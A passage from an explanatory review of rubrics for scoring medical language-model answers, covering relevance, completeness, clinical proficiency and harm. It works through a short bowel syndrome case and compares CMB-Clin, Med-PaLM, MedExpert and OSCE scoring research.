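The reply without the warning ranks first under the strict version and last under the version based on need. A rater who treats the warning as important content could also give both replies a 5 in the middle row. Instructions for raters therefore need to specify whether unrequested safety advice counts as surplus.

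Defining relevance by what the person needs is closest to what a good doctor does, but it has drawbacks as a scoring criterion. The rater has to guess what the person needs, and two raters may imagine different people. In CMB-Clin, the person asking has hardly any need for the rater to guess, because Wang and colleagues present each case as a conversation between an examiner and a candidate. This definition also overlaps with other criteria, since a rater could also penalize a missing warning under completeness or clinical proficiency.

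For a panel that already scores those two criteria, a relevance scale is most useful if it penalises surplus material, because otherwise padding doesn't lower an answer's score. Jahan and colleagues' results give this some support. Their relevance score, which measured only whether the answer addressed the question, had a negative weight (−0.31) in predicting people's preferences. They suggest that long, wordy answers scored high on relevance but were not the ones people preferred. The weight describes the effect of relevance among answers that are equal on the other eight qualities, so it doesn't mean that people dislike relevant answers, and such weights can be misleading when the qualities overlap. A scale that penalises surplus material still needs an exception for safety advice, or it will reward models for leaving out warnings.

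### What a 3 for relevance means in CMB-Clin

On the CMB-Clin scale, a 3 for relevance means "relevant, but lacking focus or key details", which mixes relevance with completeness. An unfocused answer is less relevant because it contains things that do not belong there, but an answer that lacks key details is incomplete. The wording for a 4 has a similar flaw, since it requires the answer to address the main aspects of the question.

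Answer D, for example, has two of the four parts of the reference answer written for the worked example. It is entirely about treating this patient, so one rater gives it a 5 for relevance. Another rater notices that it leaves out feeding through the gut, reads "lacking ... key details" and gives it a 3. She also takes points off for completeness, so the answer loses points twice for the same omission. If the other three scores stay the same, her 3 lowers the average of the four criteria by half a point, which is more than the difference between the first- and fourth-ranked models in the doctors' table. On the scale Shi and colleagues used, missing information does not lower relevance, so Answer D would get the top relevance score.

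Some researchers combine relevance and completeness in one score. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatologists rated the "completeness and relevance" of answers for women with inflammatory joint and muscle diseases who had questions about pregnancy and related matters. Gemini averaged 3.46 and DeepSeek 4.24. Gemini's lower score could mean that its answers omitted important points or included irrelevant material, so it doesn't show whether they need additions or cuts.

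The "usefulness" scale in *Evaluation of the Performance of Large Language Models*, on the treatment of an inflammatory disease of the spine, combines clarity, consistency and completeness in one score. The lowest score is for answers with unintelligible language, contradictions and missing information, and the higher scores are for answers in clear or partly clear language with fewer gaps. No score clearly fits an answer that contains everything important but is written in language no patient could follow.

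### Scoring the short bowel answers

The question in the short bowel case was how to treat the patient. The scores below follow the CMB-Clin wording, except that missing content does not lower the relevance score.

| Answer | Fluency | Relevance | Where a careful rater could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (technical and full) | 5 | 5 | No likely difference |
| B (the same in plain words) | 5 | 5 | A 4 for fluency, if she expects a professional style |
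| D (two of the four parts) | 5 | 5 | A 3 for relevance, if she counts missing details |
| E (the disease, with no treatment) | 5 | 2 | A 1 or a 3 for relevance |

All four get a 5 for fluency, so that score doesn't help in choosing between them. Answer C would get a 5 for both fluency and relevance, because its dangerous advice is well written and directly about treatment.

Answer E is the hardest to score for relevance. A 2, defined as "some relation to the question, but mostly off-topic", fits best because the answer covers the right disease but not its treatment. A stricter rater could give it a 1 because no sentence answers the question, and because the model had already received the diagnosis in the answer to an earlier question, so a description of the disease was of little use. A more lenient rater could see it as a relevant introduction that lacks the key details, which is almost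 exactly the scale's wording for a 3.

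## Completeness

A complete answer contains everything it should, so raters must first know what that is. Researchers have defined the required content in at least four ways. Answer D, which gives two of the four parts of the treatment for short bowel syndrome, can score anywhere from 2 to 5 depending on which standard the rater uses.

### Four standards

The simplest way to rate completeness is to divide a reference answer into points and check how many of them the model's answer makes. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, by Alexandra DeLucia and colleagues, collects definitions of completeness from earlier work, two of which take this approach. Raters who use the same reference will probably agree fairly well, but their ratings won't account for anything the reference leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes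 with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and in the larger of the two collections of notes, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Not all of these omissions are faults, since a concise note can rightly leave some facts out, but a model's answer could match one of these notes perfectly and still omit something important.

Under another standard, an answer is complete if it deals with every part of the question. This is easy to check without a reference, but patients don't always know what to ask. In one example from DeLucia and colleagues, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks what to do about itching all over her hands and feet. The reply suggests moisturiser, warm baths and loose clothing, and a visit to a doctor only if the itching is severe. That answers her question, but it leaves out cholestasis of pregnancy,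 a liver condition that causes itching and can lead to stillbirth.

In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to look for omissions, meaning missing information that could cause the patient clinical harm. By this safety standard, the reply about itching is badly incomplete, while a reply that sent the same patient to hospital for tests without explaining the disease might be complete. The rater has to know who will read the answer, because a surgeon can act safely on much less explanation than a patient can.

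The most demanding standard of completeness requires an answer to include everything an expert might add. An "informativeness" scale in DeLucia and colleagues' collection gives its top score only to answers with information beyond what the rater expected.

The table applies these standards to Answer D, which recommends feeding through a vein, fluid and salt replacement, and drugs to slow the bowel and reduce stomach acid. The scores run from 1 to 5, and another careful rater could differ by a point on most of them.

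| Standard | Score for Answer D | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example's reference answer | 3 | It covers two of the four parts |
| CMB-Clin's own reference answer | 4 | It covers three of the four points |
| Every part of the question | 5 | The only question is how to treat the patient |
| Enough to act safely | 4 | It is safe for now, but gives no next step |
| Everything an expert might add | 2 | It has no doses, blood tests, vitamins, catheter care or later treatment |

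The first two scores differ because they measure coverage of different references. CMB-Clin's reference answer, which Wang and colleagues took from a textbook, lists the drug to slow the bowel and the drug to reduce stomach acid as separate points and does not mention surgery. Answer D therefore covers three quarters of it, compared with half of the reference written for the worked example. A count of points depends on how the reference's writer divided them.

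The score for safety assumes that the reader is a doctor who is starting treatment today and will plan the later stages separately. If the doctor took Answer D as the whole plan, a 2 would be fairer. Answer D includes no instruction to start feeding through the gut, and long periods of intravenous feeding can cause bloodstream infections and liver damage. Under the most demanding standard, even Answer A, which covers all four parts of the reference, would probably get only a 3.

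Safety is the best of these standards for answers to patients, because raters give no credit for extras and base the score on what could happen to the patient. It is also the hardest to apply, since raters have to predict harm. In CMB-Clin, raters see a reference answer, so the natural standard is how much of the reference the answer covers, although the scale doesn't mention this.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

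A missing warning is harder to find than a wrong dose, which a rater can look up, because she has to think of the warning herself and then check that the answer doesn't give it in other words. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that omissions are hard to find in summaries of hospital stays because there is no fixed set of claims to verify.

In one study, researchers built software that picks out sentences from a patient's record that a summary should perhaps have covered but did not. Two clinicians then reviewed 250 of these sentences from 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% as meaningful omissions, but both confirmed only 28.4%. They often disagreed about whether an omission mattered, even though they were shown the missing sentence and didn't have to find it themselves.

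The best evidence that omissions are harder to detect than errors comes from LLM judges. Fox and colleagues made faulty copies of medical consultation notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and tested eight versions of an LLM judge on them. When a fact was added or altered, the judges ranked the faulty copy below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was removed, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. The judges had to answer without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their accuracy, but two of the versions showed the same pattern with a model from another company.

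It is less clear that clinicians have the same weakness. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 using a language model's draft replies to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The summary by epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal adequately with the errors. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. With only four faulty drafts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and editing a draft is a different task from scoring it. Still, the results suggest that busy doctors overlook most faults of both kinds.

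Detection of omissions improved when Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript first and then check the note for each one. The two methods that did this still caught only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions, and they wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the intact notes. A clinician could similarly write down the essential points before reading the model's answer. This would also make her less likely to accept the answer's choice of topics just because it reads fluently.

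### Why "all information presented" can't be literal

On the CMB-Clin scale, a 5 for completeness means "fully complete with all information presented". No answer could literally meet this description, because there is always another side effect, rare complication or test to add.

A good clinical summary leaves out most of the patient's record. Lin and colleagues studied 5,000 hospital stays, which averaged about 580 sentences of notes each. They used GPT-5 mini to compare each sentence with the summary a clinician had written at the end of the stay. The model labeled only 5.9% of the sentences as directly stated in the summary and 63.5% as unconnected to it. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians, so the exact shares are uncertain.

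What counts as "all information" also depends on who lists the facts. For Fox and colleagues' consultations, human authors listed about 24 facts per consultation. A language model listed between 25 and 33 on average, even after filtering for core facts, and a simpler method produced about 62. An answer with only the 24 facts on the human list would be complete by that list but would cover less than half of the longest one.

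A rater who took the wording of CMB-Clin's completeness scale literally could never give a 5. The doctors gave the better models averages above 4, so they must have used a narrower meaning. Readers cannot tell from the published scale what that meaning was, or whether all three doctors shared it.

### Four scales in use

Researchers have turned these standards into very different scales. Besides CMB-Clin and MedExpert, two influential early examples date from 2023. In the first, 33 physicians from 17 specialties wrote 180 questions for ChatGPT and scored the answers for completeness on a three-level scale. In the second, Google researchers included missing content in a longer questionnaire about answers from Med-PaLM, a medical language model.

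| Scale | Possible ratings | What changes the rating |
|---|---|---|
| CMB-Clin | 1 to 5, from "extremely incomplete" to "fully complete" | The amount of information |
| The 2023 test of ChatGPT | Incomplete, adequate or comprehensive | Whether parts are missing, and whether the answer goes beyond what was expected |
| Med-PaLM | Missing content of great clinical significance, of little significance, or none | The importance of what is missing |
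| MedExpert | A list of omissions, each mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening | The harm that each omission could cause |

The five descriptions in CMB-Clin are little more than adjectives, and one is confusing. A 2 means "almost incomplete", which in ordinary English would describe an answer that is just about complete. More importantly, the descriptions measure how much is missing but not how much it matters. Suppose one answer to the short bowel question leaves out only surgery, and another leaves out only intravenous feeding. Both cover three of the four parts, so both could get a 4 for "most of the information". But the patient can do without a plan for surgery for now, while without intravenous feeding he could become dangerously dehydrated and malnourished.

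The scale can still pick up large differences. When Wang and colleagues trained DISC-MedLLM on multiple-choice questions, its exam accuracy rose from 39.8% to 40.9%, but the average score GPT-4 gave its written answers for completeness fell from 2.75 to 1.89, the largest drop of any criterion. Wang and colleagues recommend criteria specific to each disease, which would let them mark intravenous feeding as essential in this case.

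In the 2023 test, the physicians rated 53.3% of ChatGPT's answers comprehensive, 26.1% adequate and 12.2% incomplete. An answer with exactly what the question required counted as adequate, and one that added useful background could count as comprehensive. Background can therefore raise an answer's rating on such a scale, but not on a safety standard.

The remaining 8.3% of answers got no completeness score because they were completely wrong. Most scales don't specify whether wrong advice counts as coverage, and this 2023 rule settles the question only for answers that are wrong throughout. It wouldn't apply to Answer C, which mentions all four parts of the treatment for short bowel syndrome but recommends stopping intravenous feeding and starting a full feed through the gut at once. A rater who checks off topics would give Answer C a 5 for completeness, while one who counts only correct advice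 would give it a 3, since only the drugs and the surgery are right.

The Med-PaLM question, whether the answer omits "any content it shouldn't", is better because an important gap gets a worse rating than a trivial one. But it has only two levels for missing content, so a missing warning that could prolong an illness and one that could lead to death would both be rated as having great clinical significance.

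MedExpert uses a scale with more levels, and its clinicians also wrote down what was missing. It contains 540 answers from five models, which each answered 108 questions that clinicians had written about prenatal care and the mental health of young adults. A mild omission in MedExpert requires no action. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) rates bad advice using the World Health Organization's classification of harm, where *mild* means something worse and can include symptoms that need extra observation or minor treatment. When two clinicians in that study disagreed about the severity of harm, the researchers kept the more severe rating instead of taking a median, so one clinician could decide the result.

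A clinician's list of omissions may itself be incomplete. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) re-examined parts of MedExpert's answers where an LLM judge and the original labels disagreed. When the judge had found a factual error that was missing from the labels, medical experts agreed with the judge in 78% of cases. Some of these errors were arguably not medical, and the study did not look at omissions. But if the original clinicians overlooked errors in the text, they probably overlooked some missing information too.

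*IatroBench* (2026) also rates omissions by harm, on a scale from 0 to 4. On one of its questions about harm reduction, GPT-5.2's answer got a 4, Llama 4's got a 2, and four other models' answers each got a 1. A scale based on the amount of information could have hidden this difference if all six answers contained about the same amount.

### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues used two datasets to test whether LLM judges could replace clinicians in finding incomplete answers. In the first, MedExpert, they counted an answer as complete if the clinicians had listed no omissions or only mild ones, which left 34% incomplete. An appendix gives a stricter rule, under which any omission makes an answer incomplete. The second was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

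Three models served as judges: Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training. Each judge used three kinds of scoring instructions:

- a three-level scale with the Med-PaLM question about missing content;
- a five-level scale based on potential harm, where a 1 means that the answer lacks critical information such as emergency warning signs, and a 5 that it also anticipates future problems;
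- a checklist for each question, where the score is the share of items that the answer meets.

For MedExpert, which has no checklists, the judges first had to write their own.

The AUC, the probability that a complete answer scores higher than an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 and was close to chance on MedExpert. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, which is no better than picking answers at random. OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage.

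Adding examples to the instructions mostly made the judges stricter. With the three-level scale, the share of incomplete HealthBench answers that Llama identified rose from 4% to 47%. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that examples do not help the judges distinguish complete from incomplete answers. Their results are a little more mixed. With the same scale and answers, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

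When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in only 24.6% of cases, some of them in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. For example, the clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against using weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice on when to stop and seek care, and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make exercise unsafe. Their scores were still similar, at 50% and 60%.

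When only the judge called an answer incomplete, the main reason in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the scoring method, was a gap that the clinician considered unimportant. When only the clinician called it incomplete, the judge had usually failed to identify the missing information. Some judges also accepted a general instruction to see a doctor in place of specific advice on what to watch for and how soon to go.

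These percentages are rough because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. It was guided by examples from two of the researchers, but the researchers report no check of its decisions against a larger human sample. They also say they left out the HealthBench checklist results, where the judges and the labels relied on the same criteria. But the percentages may include those results, because the reported counts add up to 27,135 comparisons and there could be at most 23,472 without them.

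For HealthBench, the clinician verdicts were indirect. Physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them, and DeLucia and colleagues called an answer complete if it met at least 75% of them. By this rule, 77% of the answers were incomplete, although HealthBench supplies them as ideal answers. Part of the disagreement on HealthBench is therefore between two language models, and part may come from a demanding checklist. The low AUC is not just a result of how the HealthBench labels were made, because the judges did worse on MedExpert, where the labels come directly from clinicians.

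The finding about reasons also matters for human panels, because a completeness score reduces a list of missing items to one number. Two doctors could both give Answer D a 3, one because it never mentions feeding through the gut and the other because it never mentions surgery. An agreement statistic would count this as perfect agreement. DeLucia and colleagues did not compare one clinician's reasons with another's, so we can't tell from their study whether 24.6% is unusually low. Lin and colleagues' two clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed, which suggests that human reasons also differ a good deal. Asking each rater to name the most serious omission would take a few seconds per answer and would show whether two raters gave a 3 for the same reason.

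## Clinical proficiency

Clinical proficiency covers at least six things, and the short bowel case from CMB-Clin can illustrate all of them. The patient is a 25-year-old man with less than 100 cm of small intestine left after two operations. He passes watery stools more than ten times a day, has lost about 4 kg in a month, and has slightly low blood sodium and potassium.

| Quality | Example of a fault in an answer about this patient |
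|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Stating that drugs to slow the bowel make diarrhoea worse |
| Depth | Recommending "nutritional support" without explaining what kind |
| Sound reasoning | Concluding, from the true fact that food helps the bowel adapt, that he should have a full feed today |
| Command of terminology | Writing "enteral" (through the gut) instead of "parenteral" (through a vein) |
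| Fit to the patient | Giving standard advice on fluids that ignores his low potassium |
| Safety | Stopping his intravenous nutrition before he can absorb enough food |

An answer can be good in some of these ways and bad in others. Answer C, for instance, uses every technical term correctly but recommends something dangerous, while Answer B gives sound advice in everyday words.

### What each anchor measures

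Wang and colleagues base a proficiency score of 1 on vocabulary, 2 on depth, and 3 on depth and clarity. None of these scores depends on whether the advice is correct. A 4 depends on both terminology and correctness, with minor mistakes allowed, and a 5 depends only on correctness. A higher score should mean more of the same quality, but this scale measures different qualities at different scores.

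Answer B fits two anchors. It contains no medical terminology, which makes it a 1, and everything in it is correct, which makes it a 5. Answer C shows a solid grasp of terminology, so a rater who mistook its dangerous error for a minor one could give it a 4, three points more than Answer B would get for its lack of terminology. A rater who recognised the danger would have no suitable anchor, because none of the five describes a serious mistake. The anchors for 1 and 2 describe plain or shallow answers, and Answer C is neither.

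The top anchor also covers only the knowledge that an answer presents. Answer E recommends no treatment, but its account of the disease is correct, so it could get a 5. GPT-4's scores as a judge are consistent with this reading. It gave Deepseek-llm-67B an average of 2.62 for completeness and 4.16 for proficiency, and InternLM-20B 3.25 and 4.14. The doctors probably read the anchor less literally. Their averages for the two criteria were within 0.2 points of each other for every model, so they may have taken points off for omissions under both. There is no sign in the published results that they rewarded dangerous answers for their vocabulary.

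### The case for rewarding terminology

The best defence of these anchors is that CMB-Clin imitates an examination in which the model is the candidate. Doctors read notes, write prescriptions and hand over patients in technical language, so an examiner can fairly expect a candidate to use it.

Technical terms can also be more exact. For the short bowel case, the benchmark's reference answer recommends a small amount of *isotonic* feed, which is about as concentrated as body fluids. A more concentrated feed can draw water into the bowel and make the diarrhoea worse. Answer B's "liquid food" could mean either kind. But Answer A doesn't specify the concentration either, even though it uses technical terms, so technical language isn't always precise.

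This defence justifies some credit for terminology, but no examiner would let terminology make up for the error in Answer C. The defence also applies only to answers meant for professionals. Aquila-Med used the same score points on a separate set of medical dialogues, and Answer B is better than Answer A if the reader is a patient. The simplest fix is to split the criterion into separate scores for correctness, reasoning and possible harm, and to score terminology only when the reader is a clinician.

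### Med-PaLM's twelve questions

Google researchers split medical quality in this way before CMB-Clin existed. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, wrote twelve questions for clinicians to use when rating Med-PaLM's answers. They started from earlier research and added topics from focus groups and interviews with clinicians in Britain, the United States and India. Three clinicians then tried the questions on sample answers, and the researchers revised the instructions until the three rated similarly.

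The table applies the questions to Answers B and C. The ratings are illustrative, like all the scores in the worked example.

| Med-PaLM question | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| How does it relate to the scientific and clinical consensus? | In line with it | Opposed to it |
| Evidence of correct comprehension? Of incorrect comprehension? | Yes; no | Yes; perhaps, because it overlooks how recent the operation was |
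| Evidence of correct recall of knowledge? Of incorrect recall? | Yes; no | Yes; no |
| Evidence of correct reasoning? Of incorrect reasoning? | Yes; no | Yes; yes |
| Does it contain anything it shouldn't? | No | Yes, the instruction to stop intravenous nutrition |
| Does it omit anything it shouldn't? | No | Yes, the gradual increase in feeding |
| How severe is the possible harm? | None | Severe or life-threatening |
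| How likely is the possible harm? | Unlikely | Likely |
| Is anything inapplicable or inaccurate for a demographic group? | No | No |

Asking separately about comprehension, recall and reasoning helps locate the fault in Answer C, where the facts are true but the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues asked about correct and incorrect evidence separately because a long answer can contain both.

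Clinicians, Med-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the general model on which Med-PaLM was built, answered the same 140 questions. Each answer was then rated by one of nine clinicians, who did not know its source. Med-PaLM did much better than Flan-PaLM on most criteria. The share of answers in line with scientific consensus rose from 61.9% for Flan-PaLM to 92.9% for Med-PaLM, the share with important omissions fell from 47.2% to 15.1%, and the share that could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.9%. But the share containing something inappropriate or incorrect rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. That rise amounts to about four answers and may be chance. The clinicians' share was 1.4%, which is much too far below Med-PaLM's for chance to explain the difference.

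Med-PaLM's answers were about as good as the clinicians' on consensus and harm, but they were about thirteen times as likely to include something that didn't belong. Readers might have missed this difference if the panel had given only one score for medical quality. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's answers were more detailed, which reduced omissions but left more room for mistakes.

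But the twelve questions overlap. The error in Answer C counts against it on consensus, reasoning, content and both harm questions, so adding up the results would count one mistake five times. The wording also mixes qualities that a rater would want to keep apart. For example, evidence of incorrect recall includes facts that are true but irrelevant.

### What later studies changed

The 2022 study had only one rater per answer, so it couldn't show how far clinicians agreed. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the next model, Med-PaLM 2, on the same 140 questions, with three physicians rating each new answer. The researchers also wrote 240 adversarial questions, designed to draw out harmful or biased answers. The raters agreed closely, but on the ordinary questions their ratings barely distinguished Med-PaLM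 2's answers from those written by physicians.

The researchers therefore added pairwise comparisons on 1,066 questions. For each pair of answers, a physician compared them on nine points, such as which better reflected medical consensus and which could cause more severe harm. The researchers merged the separate questions about correct and incorrect recall into one about which answer showed better recall, and did the same for comprehension and reasoning. Med-PaLM 2's answers did better than physicians' answers on eight of the nine points.

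The exception was "inaccurate or irrelevant" content, and this result is hard to interpret because the wording combines two faults. Med-PaLM 2's answers to the 140 questions had a median length of 794 characters, compared with about 338 for the physicians', so they might have contained more surplus material, more mistakes or both. Singhal, Tu and colleagues also note that their rating questions are not a formally validated instrument, despite the high agreement.

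*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared answers from five language models and from Kenyan medical graduates, most of whom had less than a year of experience, to the same 507 clinical questions written by Kenyan nurses. Two of six family physicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria adapted from earlier frameworks. A 5 is always the best score, so a high score for harm means little harm.

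| Criterion | Clinicians' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines and evidence | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Logical structure and coherence | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Clarity and professional presentation | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Fit to local culture and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
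| Omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The clinicians matched the models in avoiding unnecessary information and bias, and their advice suited local conditions fairly well. They did worst on omissions. A single proficiency score would have shown a large gap between the clinicians and the models, but not which criteria caused it.

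The comparison was uneven because Mwaniki and colleagues asked the clinicians to advise a nurse but prompted the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The clinicians' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A doctor advising a nurse can reasonably leave out what the nurse already knows. The length of an answer may also have shown raters whether a clinician or a model wrote it.

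The two physicians scoring each answer often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, depending on the criterion and the source of the answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The workload may be part of the reason. With two physicians scoring each of about 3,000 answers on eleven criteria, the panel gave more than 66,000 scores in less than four weeks, or about 11,000 per physician. At that pace, the physicians are unlikely to have considered all eleven criteria anew for every answer.

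### One overall judgment or many narrow ones

Medical schools have argued about a similar choice for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations, where examiners score them on short clinical tasks. The examiner can use a checklist of things the student should do, or give a global rating of the whole performance.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made the best-known argument against checklists in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. A common explanation is that experienced doctors reach a diagnosis with fewer questions, so they tick fewer boxes than a thorough beginner. But Wood and Pugh (2019) note that the argument rests mainly on a study with two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists with global ratings at 27 stations, testing hospital doctors in their first to fourth year of specialist training.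 At just one station, global ratings rose with experience while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Their sample had no fully trained specialists, so checklists might still underrate doctors with much more experience.

Narrow items don't guarantee that examiners agree either. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, eight raters scored videos of 22 doctors in training. The checklist's intraclass correlation was only 0.30 for whether an action was correct and 0.39 for whether it was timely. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found, by contrast, that the checklist was more reliable than the global rating for heart ultrasound. The checklist items had five levels instead of the usual two, which may explain the difference. Both formats distinguished between levels of expertise. The checklist gave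 more detailed feedback, but global ratings take less time, so examiners can assess more cases.

A long list of subjective scores may add less information than it seems to. In the emergency care study, raters scored 144 doctors on nine competencies and gave each doctor a global rating. The competency scores and the global rating correlated at 0.85, so the nine scores mostly repeated the overall impression. The checklist, which recorded specific actions, correlated with the global rating at only 0.19. It may have measured something the global rating didn't, or its low reliability may have left mostly noise. Scores on a written knowledge test correlated weakly with the global rating (0.27) and not significantly with the checklist, which makes noise more likely.

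Comparisons of the two formats can also mislead if the same examiner completes both. *The risks of thoroughness* points out that the examiner has often filled in the checklist before giving the global rating. The global rating may then seem better than it would be without the checklist.

A simple checklist also gives trivial and vital actions the same weight. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, studied a British examination that gives more marks for important items and groups related actions together. For example, an item might earn 0 marks if not done, 1 if done and 4 if done well. When they rescored the 13-station examination with simple marks, the result changed for eight students, who made up 3% of all candidates but about 30% of those near the pass mark. The weighted version was slightly more reliable.

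Someone still has to choose the checklist's items and weights, and *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* reports that doctors often disagree about both. A checklist therefore moves much of the expert judgment from scoring to the design of the checklist, so experts can settle their differences before anyone sees an answer.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, apply this approach to AI advice. They took 100 real cases in which general doctors had asked specialists for help, and listed thousands of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three experts rated each action by how far its benefits outweighed its harms. The experts also rated how severe the harm would be from taking an inappropriate action or omitting an appropriate one. The ratings can be reused for any new model, but they cover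 only the listed actions, so an unexpected mistake in an explanation could go undetected.

These examinations differ from rating text because an examiner watches a performance once, while a rater can reread an answer. The evidence still supports using a few separate scores rather than one or many. Three scores, one for correctness, one for reasoning and fit to the patient, and one for harm, would distinguish the main faults in the worked example without requiring eleven judgments per answer. An overall rating is worth adding as a fourth score because it lets the rater account for faults that the other three don't cover. Marking every sentence as correct or incorrect gives more detail but takes much longer.

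### Why harm needs its own score

Correctness is different from harm. An answer can get the year of a drug's approval wrong without endangering anyone, while Answer E contains no errors but leaves the patient untreated. Harm also has two parts, severity and likelihood, and one can be high when the other is low. Recommending penicillin without asking about allergies could kill someone, but only a small share of patients are at risk. Recommending iron tablets without mentioning their side effects would leave many patients constipated but do hardly any of them lasting harm. Raters who can give only one score for harm have to decide for themselves how to weigh a rare death against common discomfort.

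In the Kenyan study, the clinicians' answers scored 3.68 for likelihood of harm but 3.16 for severity, and the models' averages were also lower for severity. The size of the difference means little, because a point on one scale may not be equivalent to a point on the other. But the lower severity scores suggest that the physicians judged many of the possible harms to be serious but not very likely.

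One dangerous sentence can matter more than everything else in an answer, but an average gives clinical proficiency the same weight as the other three scores. If a rater gives Answer C a 5 for fluency, relevance and completeness but a 1 for clinical proficiency, its average is 4, which is higher than the doctors' averages for six of the eleven models they rated in CMB-Clin.

Averaging scores over many answers also hides how many are dangerous, which matters far more for patients than the average does. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a physician-led study in which 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to patients' questions were unsafe. If 5% of a model's answers got a 1 for clinical proficiency and the rest got a 5, its average would be 4.8.

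Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five language models score answers for seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and unnecessary cost. They took the median score for each kind, from 0 to 1, and called an answer critical if any median reached 0.4. They also reported a weighted average in which false information counted for a quarter. An answer with the worst possible score for false information and no other harm would average only 0.25 but still count as critical. No clinicians took part in the scoring, so the study can't show whether 0.4 is the right threshold.

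A harm score should cover omissions too, because doing nothing can be dangerous. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Taking none of the listed actions would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. *IatroBench* scores the two kinds of harm separately. GPT-5.2 scored lower than Mistral Large for harm from recommendations (0.09 against 0.61) but higher for harm from omissions (1.13 against 0.86), a difference that a combined score would have hidden. Another language model, Claude Opus, assigned these scores, so clinicians might judge the two models differently.

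Harm ratings are predictions, because the rater doesn't know who will read the chatbot's answer, whether they will follow it or whether a nurse will catch the mistake. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues asked raters to imagine that a patient or doctor acted on the answer, and to consider only physical and mental health. They borrowed their severity levels from a system for reporting incidents in healthcare, where the rater usually knows what happened. Even when rating reported incidents, they note, physicians often disagree about severity. Instructions can reduce uncertainty about who will use the answer and where by specifying the reader and the setting. Asking the rater to mark the sentence or omission that could cause the harm would also let a second expert check the judgment.

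## Defining what each score means

A harm score is useful only if raters who notice the same danger choose the same number. Researchers make this more likely by using anchors, which define what each score means. Some kinds of anchor work much better than others. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows how each could define a 2 on a five-point scale for advice about the short bowel case.

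| Kind of anchor | What the rater reads for a 2 |
|---|---|
| Numbers with labelled ends | Nothing; only 1 ("very poor") and 5 ("excellent") have labels |
| An adjective for each score | "Poor" |
| A consequence for the reader | "A patient treated this way could need emergency care" |
| A feature of the answer | "At least one main recommendation is wrong" |
| A sample answer | The text of Answer C |
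| A requirement for this question | "Stops intravenous nutrition before the patient can absorb enough food" |

When only the ends of a scale have labels, raters must decide for themselves what the middle scores mean. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) labels only the ends of a scale for rating how well a clinician asks about a patient's main complaint. A 1 means the clinician "appears unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional", and a 5 means thorough, systematic, fluent and professional. A thorough but clumsy interview could get a 2, 3 or 4.

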